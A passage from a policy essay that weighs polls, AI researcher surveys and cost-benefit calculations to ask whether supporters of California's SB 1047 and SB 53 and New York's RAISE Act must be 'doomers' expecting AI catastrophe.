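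The September poll is the best evidence, because people on opposite sides wrote it together. Daniel Colson, who runs AIPI, agreed on the wording with Dean Ball. The main question, reproduced in AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, described the bill's safety protocols, audits, new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general. It also included opponents' fears that the bill would concentrate power in the industry and harm open-source AI, and supporters' fears of cyberattacks and biological weapons. Respondents favored the bill by 62 percent to 25 percent, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. Majorities of Democrats (68 percent), independents (58 percent) and Republicans (53 percent) were in favor.

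Support weakened as the questionnaire went on. When respondents chose between fuller arguments from each side, 54 percent preferred the supporters' and 28 percent the opponents'. After reading which public figures and groups were on each side, they split 48 to 33, a gap of 15 points, down from 37 earlier in the questionnaire. The questions differed, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that many respondents had only weak opinions about the bill, which most had probably never read.

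AIPI's July question and the agreed one both mentioned cyberattacks and biological weapons, but not extinction or an AI system escaping control. Most respondents who gave an opinion thought the dangers mentioned were enough to justify legislation. Some may have had worse outcomes in mind, but the pollsters didn't ask about them.

### Fear and support since 2025

*Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports on an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. In the poll, 53 percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63 percent thought the same about AI becoming too advanced for humans to control. Of those who had used chatbots, 85 percent found them at least somewhat helpful.

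These survey answers can't be read as p(doom) figures, because a person who puts the chance at 20 percent might well call it "somewhat likely", and someone answering a dozen questions online may not have thought about it for long. But if a "doomer" is a person who thinks AI is likely to destroy humanity, about half of American adults were doomers a year before the 2026 warnings from inside the AI companies, so doomers were not a fringe minority.

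Support for regulation is broader still. In 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reported that 73 percent of 1,022 voters surveyed wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI. Fifty-nine percent opposed the ban, and Republicans opposed it by 50 to 31. Common Sense Media campaigns on children's use of technology, and some of its questions were about children's safety, a much more popular cause than reporting rules for frontier models.

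The Hindustan Times reported that by September 2026, eight in ten Americans supported AI regulation even if it slowed innovation, but it named no pollster. In another AIPI survey, described in NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, 83 percent favored regulating AI or slowing it down. That figure combines people who want an annual audit with people who want a halt, so it is weak evidence of support for either policy.

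The published summaries of these polls don't compare support for the bills between people who fear extinction and people who don't. That comparison would settle much of the dispute about supporters' beliefs. AIPI's summary of the September 2024 poll breaks support down by party, and the reported Yahoo results cover people's fears but not their views on regulation.

The separate results still set a rough minimum. If 80 percent of adults support regulation and 53 percent think AI is likely to destroy humanity, then at least 27 percent support regulation without holding that belief. They would make up 57 percent of the adults who don't hold it. The two figures come from different polls about a year apart, and the share who hold the belief may well have grown in between. If it had risen to 65 percent, the minimum would be 15 percent of adults, or 43 percent of those who don't hold the belief.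 "Regulation" could also mean many things besides a frontier safety bill. But it seems safe to say that a large number of Americans want rules for AI companies without thinking extinction likely.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI researchers know more about the technology than voters do, and both sides cite their estimates. Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has run the longest-running series of surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its standard question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 the median answer was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent, among 1,321 researchers who received that version of the question, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

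AI Impacts ran its newest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, gives the details. The organizers wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analyzed 1,580 of them. The median answer to the standard question had risen to 10 percent and the mean to 18.3 percent. When the organizers combined three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

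The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about two points from 2023 to 2024 and is probably a better measure of how much opinion changed. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers like 5 and 10, so a small shift in answers can move the median a long way. With 51 percent of respondents at or above 10 percent, the median would have fallen below 10 percent if about 2 percent of respondents had answered below that level instead. The mean is much higher than the median because a minority of respondents gave very high answers.

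Only about a tenth of the researchers replied, and the rest may be more or less concerned than those who did. Researchers at frontier companies are probably underrepresented because these companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts draws on. The answers also predate the AI developments of 2025 and 2026.

Most of these researchers worried mainly about harms other than extinction. When AI Impacts asked about the next thirty years, 83 percent said AI making false information easier to spread was a substantial or extreme concern. About 70 percent said the same about dangerous groups gaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses, the kind of harm covered by the weapons clauses of SB 1047 and SB 53. Only 46 percent were that concerned about a powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also reports, 3 percent named existential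 risk as their main concern when asked an open question. A researcher can consistently give extinction a 10 percent chance and worry more about something else.

These surveys cover the pace of AI development and safety research, not particular bills. In the 2024 survey, 72 percent wanted more AI safety research. When AI Impacts asked researchers what speed of global progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 percent chose faster, 34 percent chose slower, and 29 percent chose the current speed. The share choosing "much slower" rose from 5 to 9 percent.

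Opinion seems to have moved since then. Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published on AI from October 1 to 9, 2026, and nearly 40 percent wanted developers of the most advanced systems to slow down, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Thirty percent found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 percent found it somewhat plausible. Yet 48.5 percent expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, while 29 percent expected it to be bad. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development. This is probably the same survey, with those who would stop altogether added in. Even a random sample of 103 people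 has a margin of error of about ten points, so the change since 2024 may be smaller than it looks.

### Where "doomer" begins

Who counts as a doomer depends on how high a probability of catastrophe the label requires. At 10 percent, about half of the researchers in the 2024 survey would qualify, and critics would be wrong to call doomers a fringe movement. At 25 percent, about a quarter of the researchers would qualify, but Hinton and Bengio, SB 1047's most famous scientific supporters, would not. At 50 percent, the label would fit Hendrycks and Yudkowsky well but few of the other people who argued for the bill.

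Optimists and pessimists can cite the same estimate of catastrophic risk in support of their case. In 2023, the median researcher put the chance of humanity going extinct or permanently losing power at 5 percent. Someone with that estimate does not expect doom, but a 5 percent chance of such an outcome would be shocking in any other industry. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more and calls that figure "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

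The label "doomer" also implies that the danger should come before almost everything else, but many researchers with fairly high estimates evidently disagree. In the 2024 survey, 51 percent gave a probability of at least 10 percent, but only 34 percent preferred slower progress. If the same people answered both questions, at least a third of those who gave 10 percent or more were content with the current pace or wanted a faster one. AI Impacts may have asked different groups the two questions, so the fraction is approximate.

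Recent estimates from current and former AI company researchers also differ in their time periods and conditions. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, in September 2026 estimated a greater than 10 percent chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade. That is much more alarming than 10 percent over an unlimited period. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites both his estimate and that of Geoffrey Irving, a former researcher at OpenAI and DeepMind, who put the risk at about 50 percent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

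Estimates also depend on who is asked. When researchers put a slightly reworded version of the AI Impacts question to the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median answer before the event was about 50 percent, ten times the median among AI researchers in 2023. People who attend such an event are likely to be worried already. The interviews with AI company insiders that the nonprofit Palisade Research published in 2026 have a similar bias. Irving and Nanda both took part, and Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts and that members of safety teams were overrepresented, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

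Far more people expect a catastrophe, as the bills define it, than expect extinction. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave each of 18 risks a more than 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if companies and governments carried on as usual. Their list included environmental harm and unemployment, which frontier safety bills don't address and few people associate with doomers.

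The Forecasting Research Institute asked a question that matches SB 53 even more closely. In May and June 2026 it surveyed AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, on how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a median answer of 62 percent among the experts and 70 percent among the superforecasters. The death threshold is almost the same as SB 53's, and the damage threshold is a hundred times higher. But an "AI-driven event" might also include the crash of a self-piloting airliner, which SB 53's definition leaves out, so the forecasters may think the harms the law covers are somewhat less likely than these figures suggest.

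## Whether a low estimate of catastrophe can justify a safety bill

Polls and surveys measure how likely people think an AI catastrophe is, but not how likely it has to be to justify a safety bill. The standard government method for working that out is cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's expected benefits with its expected costs in money terms. Agencies use it for guard rails and air pollution limits. People can favor a guard rail on a particular bend without expecting a crash there.

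### The break-even probability

A bill's expected annual benefit is how much it lowers the annual probability of a harm, multiplied by the loss the harm would cause. The bill is worth having if this benefit exceeds its annual cost. So the smallest fall in annual probability that justifies a bill is its annual cost divided by the loss.

Suppose a bill costs C dollars a year and removes a fraction f of the yearly risk p of a harm that would cause a loss of L dollars. The bill pays for itself if f × p × L is greater than C, so p has to be greater than C ÷ (f × L), the break-even probability.

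To put deaths into the formula, governments use the value of a statistical life, the amount they assign to preventing one expected death. US agencies derive it mainly from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. If people typically want $1,420 to accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, then 10,000 of them would want $14.2 million in total, and on average one would die from the added risk. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

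A hypothetical bill costs $50 million a year and removes a tenth of the risk of an AI-assisted disaster that would kill a million people. At $14.2 million per life, the disaster would be a loss of $14.2 trillion, so the bill breaks even if the yearly risk is about 1 in 28,400. If the bill cost $5 billion a year with the same benefit, the break-even risk would be about 1 in 284. Valuing a life at $13 million instead gives about 1 in 26,000 and 1 in 260, so the exact value matters little. The table repeats the calculation for other losses, still assuming the bill removes a tenth of the risk.

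| Harm | Loss | Break-even yearly risk if the bill costs $50 million a year | Break-even yearly risk if it costs $5 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage at SB 53's threshold | $1 billion | 1 in 2 | None |
| A cyberattack as costly as NotPetya | $10 billion | 1 in 20 | None |
| A larger economic disaster | $100 billion | 1 in 200 | 1 in 2 |
| One million deaths | $14.2 trillion | 1 in 28,400 | 1 in 284 |
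| The death of all 330 million Americans | $4.7 quadrillion | 1 in 9.4 million | 1 in 94,000 |

"None" means that the bill would cost more than it saved even if the harm were certain to happen every year.

The low thresholds in the California bills are good evidence that the bills aren't only about extinction, but harms near those thresholds don't easily justify the bills. As the top of the table shows, a $1 billion harm would need a 50 percent chance of happening every year to justify even the cheap bill. SB 53's other threshold, 50 deaths, comes to only $710 million. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert estimate for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage works out to about 4 percent a year. If the typical event killed 50 people, removing a tenth of the risk would be worth less than $3 million a year. If it did $100 billion in damage,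 the same reduction would be worth about $400 million a year. To justify the bills, supporters who aren't worried about extinction therefore still need to be a little worried about harms much larger than the legal minimum.

The bottom row has the opposite problem, because a loss that large justifies almost any cheap bill. Yann LeCun puts the risk of extinction below 0.01 percent. Spread evenly over a century, that is at most 1 in a million a year, and this ceiling is still about nine times the break-even figure. But the row assumes that the bill removes a tenth of the extinction risk, and Aaronson thought SB 1047 would be close to useless against the fastest kind of AI takeover. Readers who distrust arguments from tiny chances of enormous losses can use the million-death case instead.

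A real bill covers several harms, and its benefits add up. Suppose someone puts the yearly chance of an AI-assisted disaster that kills a million people at 1 in 50,000, of a $10 billion AI cyberattack at 1 in 50, and of a $1 billion accident at 1 in 20. None of these risks alone would justify the $50 million bill. But cutting each by a tenth is worth $28.4 million, $20 million and $5 million a year, or $53.4 million in total, slightly more than the bill costs. This person puts the chance of the million-death disaster at about 1 in 500 over a century, which few people would call a doomer's estimate.

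The fraction of the risk that the bill removes matters as much as the risk itself. If the hypothetical bill removed a hundredth of the risk instead of a tenth, every break-even risk in the table would be ten times higher, and the person in the last example should oppose the bill.

### What a bill costs

No published estimate covers the whole cost of SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but there are estimates for a similar federal rule. In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed that companies with the most powerful models or computing clusters report to the government every quarter. Rinehart (2025) reviewed the bureau's figures in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. The bureau expected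 the rule to cover at most 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours each. At $100.61 an hour, the wage that economists working for California assumed for lawyers in a separate study, that is about $500,000 a year for the whole industry.

Three business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, told the bureau that 5,000 hours was far too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company guessed that each firm would pay between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. Even at the top of that range, 15 firms would pay only about $12 million a year in total. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers, and they estimated that the first year's work would take each company between 280 and 1,140 hours.

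These figures suggest that $50 million a year is a generous allowance for the paperwork in a transparency law, though Rinehart calls compliance estimates in general "notoriously unreliable". SB 1047 would have cost more than a reporting rule because it also required safety tests, a yearly outside audit and the ability to shut a model down. The direct costs of either bill would still probably be small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The $5 billion version of the invented bill represents indirect costs, where developers who fear the law delay their models or stop publishing the weights, and businesses that would have used those models lose out.

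Some other costs are harder to estimate. One commenter on Aaronson's post argued that SB 1047's $100 million threshold would protect small companies less than it seemed to, because a start-up might need expensive lawyers and expert witnesses to prove that it fell below it. That could have happened to a company near the threshold, but was very unlikely for one that had spent $5 million. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 described the cost of enforcing its whistleblower rules as "unknown but potentially significant". According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), New York's RAISE Act lets regulators write rules on how the law will work. New York's costs could therefore change without a new vote, unlike California's.

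Fines shouldn't be counted as costs in the same way as other expenses, because the public receives the money the company loses. A second state law costs less than the first, since a developer that already publishes a safety plan for California can reuse most of it in New York. The second law also does less good, because the company was already following the plan.

### The case for catastrophe spending without longtermism

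Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify putting AI catastrophe high on the public agenda. Some critics suspect that this priority depends on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future, including on people not yet born, should weigh heavily in present choices. Shulman and Thornley advise longtermists to leave the far future out of their case to governments. An argument that counts every possible future person would justify almost any sacrifice now, such as cutting Social Security or building sealed underground colonies to restart civilization, and voters wouldn't accept that. Cost-benefit analysis reflects what living people are willing to pay, so it also limits what a government should spend.

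Their calculation starts with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of three risks over the next hundred years. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10 percent and from engineered pandemics at 3 percent, and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5 percent. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83 percent, which leaves a 17 percent chance of at least one. This is equivalent to a constant risk of 1.85 percent per decade.

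Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Fewer than 9 billion people are alive, so each person's chance of dying in such an event is at least five in nine. An American's risk of dying in one over the decade is about 1 percent, after a small adjustment for people who will die of something else first. They say this is roughly ten times an American's risk of dying in a car accident over the same period.

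They then list things the US government could do about these risks, such as developing better protective equipment, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, taking missiles off hair-trigger alert and funding AI safety research. They project a cost below $400 billion over ten years and assume the whole package would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They don't prove the risk reduction would be that large, but ask readers to imagine many worlds like this one and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one of every thousand.

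A fall of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points, which across 330 million people saves 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range at the time, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only at the end of the decade. Discounted at 7 percent a year, the benefit is still worth $646 billion, against a cost of $400 billion. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the benefits to them alone exceed the cost. Shulman and Thornley think a fall of 0.5 points is more realistic, in which case the benefits would be more than five times the cost.

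#### A sceptic's number in place of Ord's

Ord's 10 percent is the largest of the three inputs and the one that people who dislike the word "doomer" are least likely to accept. He estimated a 50 percent chance that human-level AI arrives by 2120 and a 20 percent chance that it then leads to an existential catastrophe, and multiplied the two. Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates "the most speculative", although their own view of the danger is close to his. They add that the estimates needn't be accurate, since it is often enough for the risks to exceed some low value.

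Suppose a sceptic puts the AI risk at 0.1 percent over the century, a hundredth of Ord's estimate, and keeps the other two estimates unchanged. The combined risk falls from 17 to about 8 percent over the century, and from 1.85 to about 0.82 percent over the decade. Each American's risk of dying falls from about 1 percent to a little over 0.4 percent. So Ord's AI estimate accounts for more than half of the headline figure.

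The spending package holds up better than the headline result, but only on Shulman and Thornley's more hopeful assumption. If the package's effect shrinks in proportion to the total risk, the cautious version is worth about $288 billion, which is less than it costs. The version that assumes a 0.5-point fall in risk is still worth about three and a half times its cost. But the package is a poor test of AI policy, because biological defenses account for about $300 billion of the $320 billion in costs they itemize, and AI safety and governance for at most $10 billion. The AI part funds research and includes no rules for developers.

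A fairer test of a safety bill applies the same method to AI risk alone. The next table shows how much of that risk a measure would have to remove to break even, using the paper's cautious assumptions of $7 million per life and a 7 percent discount rate.

| Risk of an AI catastrophe over a century | Bill costing $50 million a year | AI research funding, $10 billion over a decade | Bill costing $5 billion a year |
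|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent (Ord) | 0.007 percent | 0.15 percent | 0.7 percent |
| 1 percent | 0.08 percent | 1.5 percent | 8 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 0.8 percent | 15 percent | 77 percent |
| 0.01 percent | 8 percent | Impossible | Impossible |

A sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 percent can favor the cheap bill if it would remove about 1/130 of the risk. To favor the expensive bill, the same person would have to believe it removes three quarters of the risk, which nobody claims for any of the frontier bills. The objection to Ord's number therefore undermines the case for costly measures but leaves the case for cheap ones mostly intact. At 0.01 percent, supporting even the cheap bill requires considerable confidence in safety plans.

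These figures cover only disasters that kill 5 billion people, and a transparency law probably helps least with disasters that large. Shulman and Thornley also make an argument that doesn't depend on forecasting anything so extreme. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century, a risk of about 1 percent a year. Cutting that risk by a fifth would be worth $32 billion a year, more than their pandemic measures would cost.

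AI has no comparable record, so the argument doesn't carry over directly, and a law about AI wouldn't prevent a natural outbreak. But the argument gives the sceptic a firmer point of comparison. If AI-assisted attacks added pandemics on the scale of COVID-19 at a rate of 1 in 32,000 a year, about a three-hundredth of the natural rate, the invented $50 million bill would break even by preventing a tenth of them. Someone who thinks a frontier model could give real help to a small group with a laboratory would probably accept a rate like that. Someone who thinks the models only repeat what is in textbooks would not, and for that person the best remaining argument for the bill is cyberattacks. If frontier models led to one attack as costly as NotPetya every 20 years, the cheap bill would just pay for itself.

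### Jones's estimate for AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) models AI as a single risk of human extinction that arrives after about ten years. He asks what share of national income people would give up to reduce that risk if they cared only about themselves. If a life is worth $10 million, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to remove a 1 percent chance of death, which is more than a year of US GDP per person (about $85,000). He also notes that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in the COVID-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3 percent, though he sees little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount.

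The size of the risk is only one input to Jones's model of how much to spend on reducing it. In his main case, the risk is 1 percent, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent. With a starting risk of 0.5 percent, it is 8.3 percent of GDP. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varying inputs, including starting risks between zero and 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in about a third of the runs, either because the risk was very small or because money did little to reduce it.

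In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) reports Jones saying that the right amount to spend was far above present spending and probably at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. Gilson describes Jones as no doomer, and Jones said a 1 percent probability was enough to justify large measures. One percent within a decade is lower than the estimates AI researchers give in surveys, but well above what Andrew Ng or LeCun would accept. When Jones sets the risk at 0.1 percent and keeps the rest of his main case unchanged, the best amount to spend is zero.

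A simple calculation also casts doubt on his headline figures. For one person, 15.8 percent of GDP is about $13,400 a year, or $134,000 over the ten years. The program lowers that person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. It therefore costs about four times as much as its benefit is worth. The most likely explanation is a mismatch of units. The model seems to compare the value of a life, measured in years of income, with one year of spending, although the program lasts ten. If so, even the first dollar spent in the main case returns only about 40 cents, and a 1 percent risk doesn't justify the kind of spending he describes. His starting point, that eliminating a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, doesn't depend on the model and still holds.

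Neither the zero at a risk of 0.1 percent nor the doubt about units is a reason to reject a cheap law, because Jones assumes that spending in general does very little. On his assumptions, $50 million a year would remove about 1/180,000 of the risk, while the invented bill removes a tenth. His model also leaves out cheap first steps, such as securing the model weights, that do far more good per dollar than later ones. At a risk of 0.1 percent, a law costing $50 million a year would pass his value-of-life test if it removed about 1/6,600 of that risk. Whether any real law does that well is uncertain, but the required reduction is far smaller than a tenth.

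Other economic models are less useful to a sceptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a thousand, because they start from much higher risks. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), for example, studies whether extra computing power for safety research should be taken from customers or from building stronger models. It assumes that full-speed development carries a 25 or a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. In the 25 percent case, early safety work using computing power taken from customers lowers the risk to 14 percent.

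Jones also explained to Gilson why AI companies might spend too little on safety even if their leaders agreed with him. Each company's leaders can reason that slowing down alone would change nothing, and that their company may be safer than its rivals, so they keep racing. The company bears the whole cost of its caution, while most of the benefit goes to others. Economists would expect too little caution in such a case whatever the size of the risk, and one of the usual remedies is to make companies liable for the harm they cause.

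### Liability and the cost of filing plans

Aaronson argued that liability costs almost nothing if AI never does serious harm, a point aimed at people who think the danger is close to zero. He expected the ordinary cases to be dull, with a fault in code written by a language model causing an accident at a dam or power station of the kind that courts deal with all the time. He wrote in reply to a reader that if an amusement park ride kills someone, a court decides whether the park, the operator or the manufacturer was at fault, and he saw no reason to treat AI differently. At least one commenter said the liability argument had helped change his mind about the bill.

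Most of the cost of a safety plan is the same whether or not a disaster happens. Lawsuits happen only after a disaster, so their expected cost falls with the probability of one. If a bill contained only liability rules, its expected benefits and costs would both be proportional to the risk, and the risk would cancel out of the break-even formula. An optimist and a pessimist whose risk estimates differed by a factor of a thousand could then reach the same view of the bill, as long as they agreed that the threat of a lawsuit makes companies more careful and that the extra care is worth more than the legal fees.

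A low probability of catastrophe reduces both a liability bill's expected benefits and the damages companies should expect to pay. The two effects don't fully cancel, because companies act on their own fears and not on the sceptic's estimate. A developer that worries about a jury may keep its model's weights private even if the danger is imaginary, and the public then goes without them every year, whether or not a disaster occurs. A sceptic might also expect an ambitious attorney general to blame an AI company after an attack with many causes. SB 1047 reduced that risk, but couldn't eliminate it, by requiring a material contribution from the model and a failure to take reasonable care.

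Liability is also weakest for the largest harms. A company can't pay $14.2 trillion for a million deaths, so the threat of liability deters it no more than the threat of bankruptcy. In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell gave this as one of the main reasons for having safety rules in advance as well as lawsuits afterwards. A person who takes the million-death case seriously will therefore want the plans and tests too, and those must still pass the break-even test.

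Neil, the commenter on Aaronson's post who expected companies to copy one another's safety plans, considered four possible outcomes of the filing requirement. If the companies happened to settle on exactly the right precautions, the law would succeed. If no disaster was coming, because the technology wasn't that dangerous or something else prevented it, the plans would be a pure waste of money. If a company ignored the law and caused a disaster, the state would collect some extra penalties. He worried most about a disaster that happened despite full compliance, caused by a flaw that all the plans shared.

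The waste he describes is real, and it is the fixed cost in the formula. At $50 million a year, it is about 15 cents per American. One reader who expected AI to kill everyone praised SB 1047 for having "very low costs in the cases where it benefits nobody".

Copying another developer's safety plan can reduce some risks and increase others. Suppose there are five developers and each one's plan has a 2 percent chance of a fatal flaw. If the plans are independent, the chance that at least one developer fails is nearly 10 percent. If all five use the same plan, the chance is 2 percent, but all five then fail together. The average number of failures is the same either way. Copying therefore makes a disaster less likely when a single failure is enough to cause it, such as a model helping someone release a virus. Copying is more harmful when simultaneous failures are worse than separate ones, as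 with attacks on several power grids on the same day, or when the companies would otherwise have learned from the one whose approach worked better.

Daniel Kokotajlo replied to Neil that variety helps only if something selects the better approaches, and that without a law the race between companies tends to reward the worse ones. He expected that companies under SB 1047 would still try different things but would feel some pressure to look careful to outsiders, which he thought was better than having no plan or keeping it private. Neil's argument also assumes that the common plan would be no better than what companies do now. Stelling and colleagues gave most companies' safety policies low grades, so most of those companies would have improved by copying the best one.

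Whatever its merits for SB 1047, Aaronson's argument gives little support to the laws that passed. SB 53 and the RAISE Act penalize developers for failing to publish, report or follow their own plans, not for harm their models cause. The Future of Privacy Forum puts New York's maximum fine for repeat violations at $3 million, three times California's cap. A company can owe such fines in a year when nothing has gone wrong, so someone who thinks AI catastrophe is absurd has no reason to assume the laws cost nothing. That person could still accept them to guard against cyberattacks or because they cost so little, but not because they will never apply.

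## Whether the costs and risks can be estimated well enough

The break-even calculation takes four inputs: how likely a harm is, how large it would be, how much of the risk a law removes and what the law costs. Engineers can look up all four for a guard rail, but critics say supporters of the bills are guessing at most of them for an AI catastrophe, and that the calculation turns those guesses into one figure that looks like a measurement. This is probably the best objection to defending the bills on cost-benefit grounds.

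### Ng and "hypothetical risks"

Andrew Ng's version of the objection is the best known, and KQED reported that his post against SB 1047 drew more than a million views on X. He told the station that the bill was worth amending because "a bad bill is better than a very bad bill". He still thought it wouldn't make AI safer, because it addressed the risks of a technology instead of the risks of its applications. He has compared AI models to electric motors, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. On that view, a regulator can test blenders and count the injuries they cause, but can't say how dangerous motors are in general.

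Ng's distinction helps explain why the estimates are so poor. A legislature that regulated AI in cars and hospitals would soon have accident records to work from. But some of the harms in the bills don't come from a specific application that could be regulated. Someone who used a chatbot to make a virus, for example, would be misusing a general model, and its developer would have had the best chance to test for that danger beforehand.

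Calling a risk hypothetical also doesn't show how large it is. KQED quoted an open letter in which four supporters called SB 1047 "remarkably light-touch" relative to the scale of the risks. They assumed the risks are large, while Ng assumed they are small or too vague to act on.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on extinction forecasts

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a fuller argument in a July 2024 essay titled *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They considered three ways to estimate such a probability. An insurer works out the chance of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, but there are no past AI takeovers or closely similar events to count. Scientists can sometimes use a well-tested theory to calculate the chance of something nobody has seen, but nobody has such a theory of advanced AI. The remaining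 method is personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor regard the resulting estimates as feelings expressed as numbers.

Forecasters with good records don't solve the problem, they argued, because success with ordinary events is little evidence of skill with very rare ones. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1 percent chance when the true chance is 0.1 percent. The chance that none of them happens is about 90 percent, but it would be about 37 percent even if the forecaster were right. Someone who sees no disasters therefore can't easily tell whether the forecaster was accurate or wrong by a factor of ten.

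Narayanan and Kapoor also objected on grounds of legitimacy, writing that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. One of their main examples was restricting the release of open models, which burdens many people who don't share the belief.

Scott Alexander had answered part of this in February 2024, in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He pointed out that people put probabilities on one-off events such as wars and elections all the time, and that events that good forecasters give a 20 percent chance happen about 20 percent of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this, because forecasters' track records consist mostly of events much more likely than extinction.

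A better reply is that policy often needs only a rough figure, as Shulman and Thornley said of their own estimates. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Months of argument barely narrowed the gap. Spread evenly over the period, these estimates are about 1 in 2,600 and 1 in 20,500 a year. A $5 billion law that removed a tenth of the extinction risk would break even at the 1 in 94,000 calculated earlier, so both groups should favor it. If the law removed only a hundredth of the risk, the experts should favor it and the superforecasters should oppose it. If it removed only a thousandth, both should oppose it.

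So an eightfold disagreement about how likely doom is can matter less than a disagreement about how well the law works. This only partly defends the calculation, since forecasters have no track record of predicting how well AI laws work either.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't oppose every rule. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they recommended policies that gather evidence and make society more resilient, because these are useful whichever forecast turns out to be right. Their objection is therefore stronger against SB 1047's ban on risky releases than against SB 53's reporting duties.

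### What risk managers suggest instead

Specialists in risk management share some of the critics' doubts about cost-benefit analysis. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a review of the standards and research available to frontier AI developers, calls the method "poorly suited to safety-critical, high-uncertainty environments", partly because it struggles with harms that nobody can quantify. For loss of control over an AI system, there are no historical data. The paper also warns that a single score can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. It mainly concerns companies' decisions, such as whether to release a model, but a government weighing a law lacks the same data.

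Other hazardous industries often set a limit on acceptable risk instead. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. A limit avoids putting a price on a life, but applying it still requires a probability. Engineers in those industries get one from failure records and detailed models of their equipment. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of skill at which a model triggers extra safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues point out that these thresholds are better at capturing whether a harm is possible than how likely it is.

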